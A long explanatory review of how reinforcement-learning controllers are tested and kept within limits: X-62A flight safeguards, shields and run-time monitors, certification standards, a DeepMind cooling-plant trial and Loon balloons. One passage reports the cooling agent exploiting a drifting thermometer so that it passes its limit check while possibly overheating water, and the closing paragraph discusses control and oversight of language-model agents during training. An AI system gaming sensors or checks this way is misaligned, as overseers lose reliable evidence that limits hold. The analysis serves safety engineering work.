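In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, but it doesn't show how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing a line of code.

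AFRL used the X-62A to help prepare algorithms for the XQ-58A drone. According to the U.S. Air Force, the algorithms went through millions of hours of simulation, ten X-62A flights, hardware-in-the-loop tests and ground tests before they flew the drone. Thomas (2024) reports that the team also used STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding control actions that would be dangerous in particular circumstances. A command limiter restricted what the agent could command, and the system disabled the agent if the drone exceeded its speed or altitude limits.

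### What the rules required and what the flights revealed

Shield AI's agents had to win more than 90 percent of the fights they began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10 percent of those they began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agents flew and how accurately they aimed. In flight, the crew had to stop an engagement if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

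Even agents that met these marks behaved differently in the air. DARPA reported "some differences" between the first flights and the simulations but no major problems, and didn't describe the differences. Shield AI says that pilots on early flights found the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company reports better precision and safety in the next tests but gives no figures. Engineers could not have found the problem from the win rate alone, because an agent that rushes at its opponent may win often in simulation.

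The safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, according to Kohler. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in DARPA's video who says that no flight in the campaign broke the training rules, which set the standards for safe and ethical conduct. This is good evidence that the agents and safeguards worked as a whole, but weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because the aircraft also had an automatic safety system. If that system stopped an agent just before it broke a rule, no violation would be recorded. Neither account says how often the system intervened.

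The automatic system consists of *safety trips*. The Air Current reports that they date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits and stayed the same when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft in 2022. They cover the permitted range of flight conditions, collisions with the ground or other aircraft, and the use of weapons. Because the trips don't depend on the agent, AFRL's team didn't have to show that each new network was safe by itself, and could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

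### The programme up to 2026

The Air Force Secretary flew in the X-62A in May 2024 while an agent controlled it. Test flights continued, but *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, pointed out that the aircraft's tests did not include real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

Also in 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that the project, Have Remy, trained its agents in simplified simulations with random variations to see whether their skills would transfer to the real aircraft. An agent that has practised under many slightly different conditions is less likely to depend on the details of one inaccurate simulator. The team also used flight data to improve the agents. The Aviationist (2026) quotes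 Lockheed Martin as saying that engineers could test updates in hours.

The first tests with a real targeting sensor took place in April 2026. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the aircraft into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, which followed three months of integration and ground testing. That month, the school integrated an agent from an outside developer into the X-62A's systems and tested new safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power.

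The Air Force has also been converting six other F-16s for larger-scale tests. Stassis (2026) reported in July, in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, that the modified aircraft had begun flights and autonomy tests.

### How a shield works

A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches a limit may act too late. An aircraft that is descending fast at 10,000 feet will go below 10,000 feet whatever its controller does. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a monitor that plans ahead, which they call a *shield*. They construct it before the agent starts to act:

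1. Write the safety requirement in temporal logic.
2. Build a simplified model of the environment that includes everything that could happen after each action.
3. Treat the model as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome. Find the set W of states from which the controller can still avoid a violation forever.
4. While the agent acts, allow an action only if every possible outcome is in W.

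Suppose an aircraft has to stay at or above 10,000 feet. Once per second, its agent can raise the rate of descent by 50 feet per second, keep it the same or lower it by 50. If the new rate is v, the aircraft loses v feet in the next second, then v − 50 in the one after, and so on until it levels off. Even with the fastest recovery, the total loss is

v + (v − 50) + … + 50 = v(v + 50) / 100

The shield allows an action only if the aircraft has at least that much height above the floor. In the table, the agent commands a faster descent every second, and the shield replaces this with the nearest allowed action.

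| Height above floor (feet) | Rate of descent (feet per second) | Height needed: faster | Height needed: same | Height needed: slower | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 750 | 500 | 300 | same |
| 400 | 200 | 750 | 500 | 300 | slower |
| 250 | 150 | 500 | 300 | 150 | slower |
| 150 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 50 | same |
| 50 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 50 | slower |
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 0 | slower |

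The aircraft levels off at exactly 10,000 feet. A simple trip that activated only when the aircraft reached that floor, descending at 200 feet per second, would have let it sink another 300 feet. The shield intervenes only when escape is still possible but one wrong action would make it impossible, as in the boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as their example. It holds 100 litres and fills at up to 2 litres per second, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore blocks any command to open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

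A shield can go before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent and replace its unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. But an agent that trains with such a shield may never learn to avoid dangerous actions, since the shield always corrects them. The shield then has to stay on after training, and testing the agent without it would be a poor guide to how the system behaves in use.

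### What the monitor must know about the aircraft

The shield requires no information about the agent's network, so the network's size doesn't matter, unlike in the proofs about ACAS Xu. But the shield in the example does rely on the aircraft's height, its rate of descent and how fast it can slow that descent.

If the aircraft could change its rate of descent by only 25 feet per second each second, the recovery that begins 400 feet above the floor would take 700 feet and end at 9,700 feet. If the aircraft responded at the expected strength but one second late, it would lose another 200 feet first and level off at 9,900 feet. An altimeter that read 100 feet too high would also make it level off at 9,900 feet.

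The model therefore has to allow for the weakest response, longest delay, largest sensor error and worst wind the aircraft could meet. A more cautious model gives the agent less freedom. With the weaker response, the shield would require 900 feet instead of 500 to let the agent keep descending at 200 feet per second. If the aircraft does something the model doesn't include, the guarantee no longer applies.

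Engineers have tested a related monitor on the X-62A. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew it in 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, deliberately tried to break the limits. Their monitor, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately. The manoeuvre is a level turn of 180 degrees. Guardrails finds the smallest safety margin m along the predicted path, checks that the manoeuvre reaches a safe end, and blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

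command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, m))

The constant β sets how early the monitor starts to take over. With β at 0.01 per foot, a margin of 300 feet gives the backup 5 percent of control and a margin of 100 feet gives it 37 percent. At a margin of zero, the backup has full control.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and descend through a floor at 18,700. The aircraft stayed between the two. But when the pilot pulled back hard against a 4 g limit, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The monitor had kept its own command within the limit, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model predicted. The team still counted all 14 tests as successes. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving an extra margin or using a better model of the controls.

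The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and both simplifications matter more near a limit. The blending also caused a mild up-and-down motion while the pilot pushed against the floor. Giving the backup more control would reduce this motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

### Civil aviation guidance

The X-62A is a research aircraft, and its safe flights do not authorize the use of learned pilots in airliners. In DARPA's 2024 video, James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

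A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), now in its second issue, gives guidance on machine learning for Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. Level 3 is for more independent automation. An agent that flies the aircraft while people only supervise would probably be Level 3, so the paper gives the agent's developer no complete route to approval, whatever the training method.

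A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on an industry standard called ED-324/ARP6983. It is meant to set out how to develop aviation products that contain machine learning and show that they are safe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the committee met that date.

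By then the committee had published two documents, but a developer could not use either to get an agent approved. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) lists concerns and explains what a standard would need. *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) defines terms, mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. It explicitly excludes guidance and safety objectives.

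In 2025, EUROCAE listed a draft of a separate report on reinforcement learning, covering its "considerations and gap analysis" for ED-324/ARP6983, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The plan for a gap analysis suggests that the committee doesn't think the main standard fully covers reinforcement learning. Even if both documents appear on time, developers will have the standard for a year before the committee explains where it falls short for reinforcement learning agents.

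Learning in service also complicates approval, because an approval normally applies to one version of the software and the agent would keep changing it. A research aircraft with a safety pilot can more easily tolerate software that changes this way. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes an adaptive control system tested on the X-62A and a planned next version that will correct flight control errors through online learning.

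### Evidence for a test flight and for certification

The X-62A team had to show that a bad agent would not cause an accident during a planned flight. Most of its evidence concerned the safeguards around the agent: safety trips with a long record, limits on height and distance, a gradual build-up, and a test pilot who could take over. The engineers could change the agent without having to change any of these safeguards.

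A certification authority would also have to consider unplanned flights, in bad weather or crowded airspace, with ordinary crews. It would want evidence about the exact software version that will fly passengers. The 21 flights provide little, because the software kept changing. Even if the same agent had flown all 21 without a failure, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13 percent of such flights. Engineers aim to keep the most serious failures in airliners below one in a billion flight hours. Showing this through test flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so an authority has to rely largely on evidence about how the system was designed and checked.

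A run-time monitor could reduce the evidence needed about the network. A shield's rules and its model of the aircraft are much easier for an authority to examine than thousands of weights. But the authority would need strong evidence that the model is right in all permitted conditions, and the overshoots on the X-62A show that a simplified model can be slightly wrong even in good conditions.

The monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it disconnects the agent. On the X-62A, a test pilot can take over thousands of feet above the ground. An airliner has to land, so it can't stay above a floor of 10,000 feet, and disconnecting the agent just before touchdown could be more dangerous than leaving it on. Even if a shield prevents specified bad events, a poor agent may still be unable to complete the landing.

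## What published studies test, and how deployed controllers were tested

The X-62A team relied mainly on safeguards around the agent, but researchers who publish testing methods usually examine the agent itself, nearly always in a simulator. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of these methods published between 2013 and May 2025. About 28 of them, or 57 percent, came out in 2023 and 2024.

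Most of the studies deal with single agents and test robustness or safety. The review identifies eleven gaps. For example, researchers haven't validated their testing frameworks in real applications, and goals such as fairness and generalisation (coping with situations that the agent didn't train on) need specialised tests. The review also names four challenges:

- Because agents and environments behave randomly, a method may find a fault on one run and miss it on the next.
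- Measuring whether a set of tests is sufficient takes too much computation on large systems.
- Failures are defined differently from those of ordinary software, which makes faults hard to identify.
- Researchers validate their methods on simple tasks and with underdeveloped oracles.

Sunba and colleagues call their work the first literature review on testing reinforcement learning systems. The 2023 review by Mazouni and colleagues overlaps with it but covers neural-network policies trained by any method. Of its 18 papers, which date from 2018 to early 2023, five are about formal verification and 13 about testing. Four of those 13 test networks on individual images instead of running them through whole episodes. Landers and Doryab cover only formal verification, so their survey leaves out most of the search tools in the other two reviews.

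The increase from 18 papers to 49 is therefore a poor measure of how fast the field grew. Mazouni and colleagues also started from the 2022 editions of selected conferences and journals and followed the references, rather than trying to find every paper.

According to their review, many tools meant to work on any task need an expert to write the rules for changing a test case. Tools that alter the scene during a run need further rules to keep it realistic, such as a limit on how fast the weather can change. Mazouni and colleagues also asked for more studies that compare methods. The replications of MDPFuzz and MORLOT appeared the following year, and both cast doubt on the original results.

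### The most common test subjects

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the paper that introduced Prior Random Testing, lists the environments that more than two papers in Sunba and colleagues' review used:

| Environment | Papers |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 12 |
| Mountain Car | 8 |
| Lunar Lander | 7 |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 |
| CARLA | 4 |
| Cooperative navigation | 3 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid | 3 |
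| Super Mario Bros. | 3 |
| Taxi | 3 |

About a quarter of the 49 studies used CartPole. Some studies used several environments, so adding the numbers would count those studies more than once. All nine environments are simulations, and CARLA is the only one that models a commercial use in any detail.

Small tasks are useful for research because they run quickly, other teams can repeat the experiments, and a researcher can sometimes map every region where the agent fails, as Mazouni and Gotlieb did for Lunar Lander. But a method that works on CartPole may not work on a larger system. µPRL's strong tests, for instance, killed most of the mutants on CartPole but few of those on the walking robot.

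### What Gimitest standardises

Connecting a testing method to a new simulator takes work, which may be one reason why researchers keep returning to the same tasks. Gimitest, the tool by Gross and colleagues, reduces this work by using two functions that most of these simulators share. The function *reset* starts a new episode, and *step* carries out one action. Gimitest adds places before and after each function where testers can insert their own code. A single step then goes as follows:

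1. Change the environment if the test requires it, and check the action that the agent has chosen.
2. Run the simulator's normal *step* function.
3. Check the new state against the oracle.
4. Change the environment or the agent's next observation, for example by adding an error to the altimeter reading.

A separate component logs the states, actions and rewards. In Lunar Lander, Gross and colleagues set the initial push on the lander in code that runs after *reset*. They could then run random testing, an evolutionary search and a version of MDPFuzz without rewriting the connection to the simulator. The two guided searches found specific clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. In CartPole, they made tests easier by reducing the pole's starting angle, and found more than 100 cases where the agent passed the original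 test but failed the easier one.

Gimitest also works with several agents. In Connect Four, a trained second player won every game after four of the seven opening moves and lost after the other three.

Gimitest doesn't provide standard oracles, budgets or test subjects, so results from two teams that use it may not be comparable. Gross and colleagues haven't studied it with third-party simulators such as CARLA, and it can't yet run tests in parallel. The only earlier use they mention is the replication of MDPFuzz, and three of the Gimitest paper's four authors also worked on that replication.

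### A cooling plant without a simulator

Gimitest requires a simulator that testers can restart at any time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work done without an accurate simulator. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane Technologies, tested an agent on two real cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

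The plants cool water that carries heat out of the buildings. Normally, a set of rules called the Sequence of Operations decides which machines to run and at what temperatures and flow rates. In the experiments, the agent, called BCOOLER, chose these settings instead. The task differs from CartPole in almost every way that matters to a tester:

| | CartPole | Cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 numbers | 50 measurements |
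| Action | left or right | 12 settings |
| Where the agent can practise | simulator | the working plant |
| Time between decisions | a fraction of a second, simulated | 5 minutes |
| Decisions per day | as many as the computer can simulate | 288 |

BCOOLER's reward is the plant's energy use with a minus sign. To choose an action, it works through these steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the constraints on actions.
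2. For each combination, have ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each measurement that has a limit.
3. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the ten predictions. Discard a combination if the average plus one standard deviation goes over an upper limit. For a lower limit, subtract the standard deviation instead.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest energy use after adding one standard deviation.
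5. In 5 percent of decisions, explore instead. Subtract the standard deviation from the energy use and choose at random, with a preference for low values.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and three combinations remain after step 1. Each cell gives the average prediction and its standard deviation.

| | Highest water temperature (°F) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 10 |
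| B | 44.5 ± 0.8 | 470 ± 10 |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 490 ± 30 |

B would use the least power, but the agent rejects it because 44.5 + 0.8 is above 45. It then normally chooses A, which scores 510, over C, which scores 520. When it explores, A scores 490 and C scores 460, so it is more likely to choose C and learn from the result.

This filter does a similar job to a shield, but it uses learned predictions instead of a model that includes the worst case. If the networks underestimate the temperature, the filter may allow a bad action.

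### Unit tests as a release gate

Before the trial, the team had less than a year of records from the old controller, and many of the settings in those records never changed. The networks could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand for cooling, and their predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all. Such networks are almost useless for choosing between 100,000 combinations of settings.

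To detect this problem, Luo and colleagues wrote unit tests for the networks. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting, and compared the predicted effect with the effect they expected from expert knowledge and past data. For example, at one outdoor temperature range, two chillers use more power than one when the demand for cooling is 200 tons (about 700 kW), but less when it is 800 tons. The team collected a few dozen relationships of this kind and combined the results into one score:

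score = average over all relationships of [ average |predicted change − expected change| / n ]

where n puts the relationships on a common scale. Suppose that turning off one of two chillers should save 40 kW, and n is 50. A network that ignores the number of chillers predicts no saving and scores 0.8. One that predicts a saving of 30 kW scores 0.2, which is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

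The tests are closely related to metamorphic tests and have a similar weakness, because an expected effect can be wrong, for instance if the old records don't separate the effects of the chillers from those of the weather. A good average can also hide one badly learned relationship. The tests check only the predictions, so they can't show how the plant will behave after hours under the agent's control.

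The team reduced the number of measurements from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions different inputs so that the networks would respond to the settings. The average prediction error sometimes increased, but the team accepted this because the unit tests improved. The networks still misjudged some settings, such as the number of condenser water pumps. The team therefore stopped training on the old controller's records and used only BCOOLER's, even though the old controller had left about ten times as many.

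### Limits and the return to the old controller

The agent had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. It could guarantee the action constraints by checking each command before sending it. The measurements also depended on the weather and the building, so the team accepted a small amount of violation there.

The old controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the agent's commands. The old controller automatically took over again if the agent broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or failed to produce an action. Staff on either side could also turn the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its choices. The building's control system checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

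BCOOLER used handwritten rules to choose how many chillers to run, because its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off requires predicting demand two hours ahead. The energy savings therefore came from both learned and handwritten control.

### Nine and thirteen percent

Luo and colleagues compared the agent with the old controller by having each run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller could still affect the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

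This grouping matters because one controller may happen to get easier weather. Suppose the average energy use per hour is as follows:

| | Agent | Old controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hours | 90 kWh | 100 kWh | 10% |
| Hot hours | 190 kWh | 200 kWh | 5% |

If 60 percent of the agent's hours are cool but only 40 percent of the old controller's are, the agent averages 130 kWh overall and the old controller 160 kWh, so the agent appears to save 19 percent. Comparing them separately in cool and hot hours, and weighting the two groups equally, shows a saving of 7.5 percent.

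In the real experiments, the agent saved about 9 percent on the campus and 13 percent at the mixed-use site. It stayed within the limits on measurements about as often as the old controller did. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the experiments, so the baseline was stronger than an average plant's.

The experiments took place between the warm and cool seasons. The agent saved more in cool weather and at low demand, and less when the machines were running near full capacity, so it might have saved less over three months of summer heat. The savings grew over time at one site, which could be due to more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The team retrained the networks every day, so the result applies to a supervised learning system rather than to one fixed policy.

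*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Luo and colleagues' work on BCOOLER as two live experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, though Luo and colleagues describe the algorithm used there as similar to their own. The line between reinforcement learning and ordinary predictive control isn't sharp, since BCOOLER looks only three decisions ahead and in that respect resembles predictive control.

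### Conflicting constraints and drifting sensors

Many of the problems came from the specification. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their requirements as inequalities. Some of the resulting constraints contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues discovered that others were too strict when the old controller took actions that the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. They had to work with Trane to relax the constraints.

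Some sensors were also stuck on one value or gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the limits engineers had set for them. The team made a checklist of these faults at the first site, which made the checks at the second much quicker.

Sensors also drifted, and BCOOLER learned to compensate. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, which had a limit of 45°F. The agent could set the chiller to 47°F and still get water that measured 45°F at the main thermometer. This saved energy, but if somebody recalibrated the chiller, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, which is over the limit, unless the agent noticed the change. Passing a test before the recalibration would be little evidence that the agent would stay within the limit afterward.

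### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons about 20 km above the ground to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines, so a controller could steer them only by moving them up or down into wind that blew in a useful direction. Wind forecasts contain errors, and a balloon can measure only the wind around it.

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained in simulation. According to Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*, the team added random noise to historical wind records to expose the agent to a wider range of winds. AI Business reports that the team ran an early test, then a larger one with an updated controller, and then fully deployed that controller. Cosmos reports that in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, balloons with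 the learned controller got back into position faster than those with a conventional one and used a similar amount of battery power.

The team measured the share of time that a balloon spent within 50 km of its target. AI Business gives averages of 40.5 percent for the old controller, StationSeeker, and 55.1 percent for the learned one, a difference of about 3.5 hours per day. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the figure of about 55 percent to flights lasting several days or weeks, and cites simulations in which success depended heavily on the season and the region. A fair comparison therefore needs similar winds for both controllers, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but difficult in the air.

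Bellemare and colleagues argued that forecast errors, sparse wind measurements and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control methods. Five years later, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, tried one. Their planner works as follows:

1. Generate several possible sequences of movements up and down.
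2. Use a model of the balloon and the wind forecast to predict where each sequence would take it.
3. Start with the best sequence and adjust it up to 100 times to keep the balloon closer to its target without draining the battery.
4. Carry out the first part of the plan, then make a new plan from the balloon's actual position.

In Google's public balloon simulator, the planner spent up to 24 percent more time within range than the learned controller, a gain of 1.8 hours per day. This implies that the learned controller stayed within range for about 7.5 hours, or 31 percent of the day. The earlier figure was 55 percent, so the score depends heavily on the test conditions. The planner needed no training but took more computation for each decision.

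The result weakens the claim that conventional methods can't do the job, but it doesn't prove that the planner would have done better on Loon's balloons. The planner used a model of the same simulated balloon on which the team tested it, although it still beat the learned controller when it used simpler models of the balloon and the wind. The simulator's forecast errors were also artificial. Pasetsky and colleagues point out that earlier work had mostly compared learned controllers with simple handwritten rules. A new controller can beat the one it replaces and still be worse than a method that nobody has tried.

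Even in the simulator, a safety rule stops the controller from pumping in air to descend once the battery falls below 2.5 percent of its capacity. The rule stays in force until the charge is back above 5 percent.

Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called Loon's controller the world's first deployment of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system. Loon shut down in 2021, so the controller has only a short service record, but the team released its flight data.

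### How far academic tools fit this work

Most published search tools would have been difficult to use on the cooling plants. MDPFuzz and Indago restart the environment from thousands of different conditions, but an engineer can't reset a shopping centre to a hot afternoon with the same number of visitors. Luo and colleagues could test their networks' predictions before the trial, but had to test the agent's control of the plant while people were using the buildings.

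Loon did have a simulator, so searching for failures would have been more practical there. A tester could have looked for winds that carried a balloon out of range or drained its battery even though a better sequence of movements existed. Pasetsky and colleagues' planner could help find such cases. If it keeps a balloon in range in winds where the learned controller doesn't, the failure was avoidable. Their own comparison measured average performance, so it doesn't identify these failures.

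Research on developers' experience, such as the RLExplorer debugging study and µPRL's collection of reported faults, has concentrated on training. Neither study shows how a company decides that a finished agent is ready for use. The cooling project documents this decision in detail for one agent, but its unit tests depended on knowledge of chillers that would not help in testing a balloon controller.

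Researchers could investigate the lack of real-world validation that Sunba and colleagues identified. Before a field trial, they could use an academic tool to predict where the agent will fail, then compare its predictions with the problems that occur. They would also need to count the problems that the tool missed. In the cooling trial, the missed problems might well have included the contradictory constraints and the sensors with the wrong units, because a simulator built from the same specification could contain the same mistakes.

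### Safety cases for language-model agents

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which can use software tools and may affect real computer systems during training. In September 2026, OpenAI said that training runs for its most capable models should not continue without safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For a training run, it must identify the harm the agent could do with its tools and network access, and show either that the agent is unable to cause that harm or that controls would prevent it. If the argument relies on people stopping the run, it must also show that they would notice a problem in time. Tests of a single version aren't enough because training keeps changing the agent. Developers therefore need controls that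 would still work against a more capable version, and must decide in advance when to test again and which results would make them stop the run.
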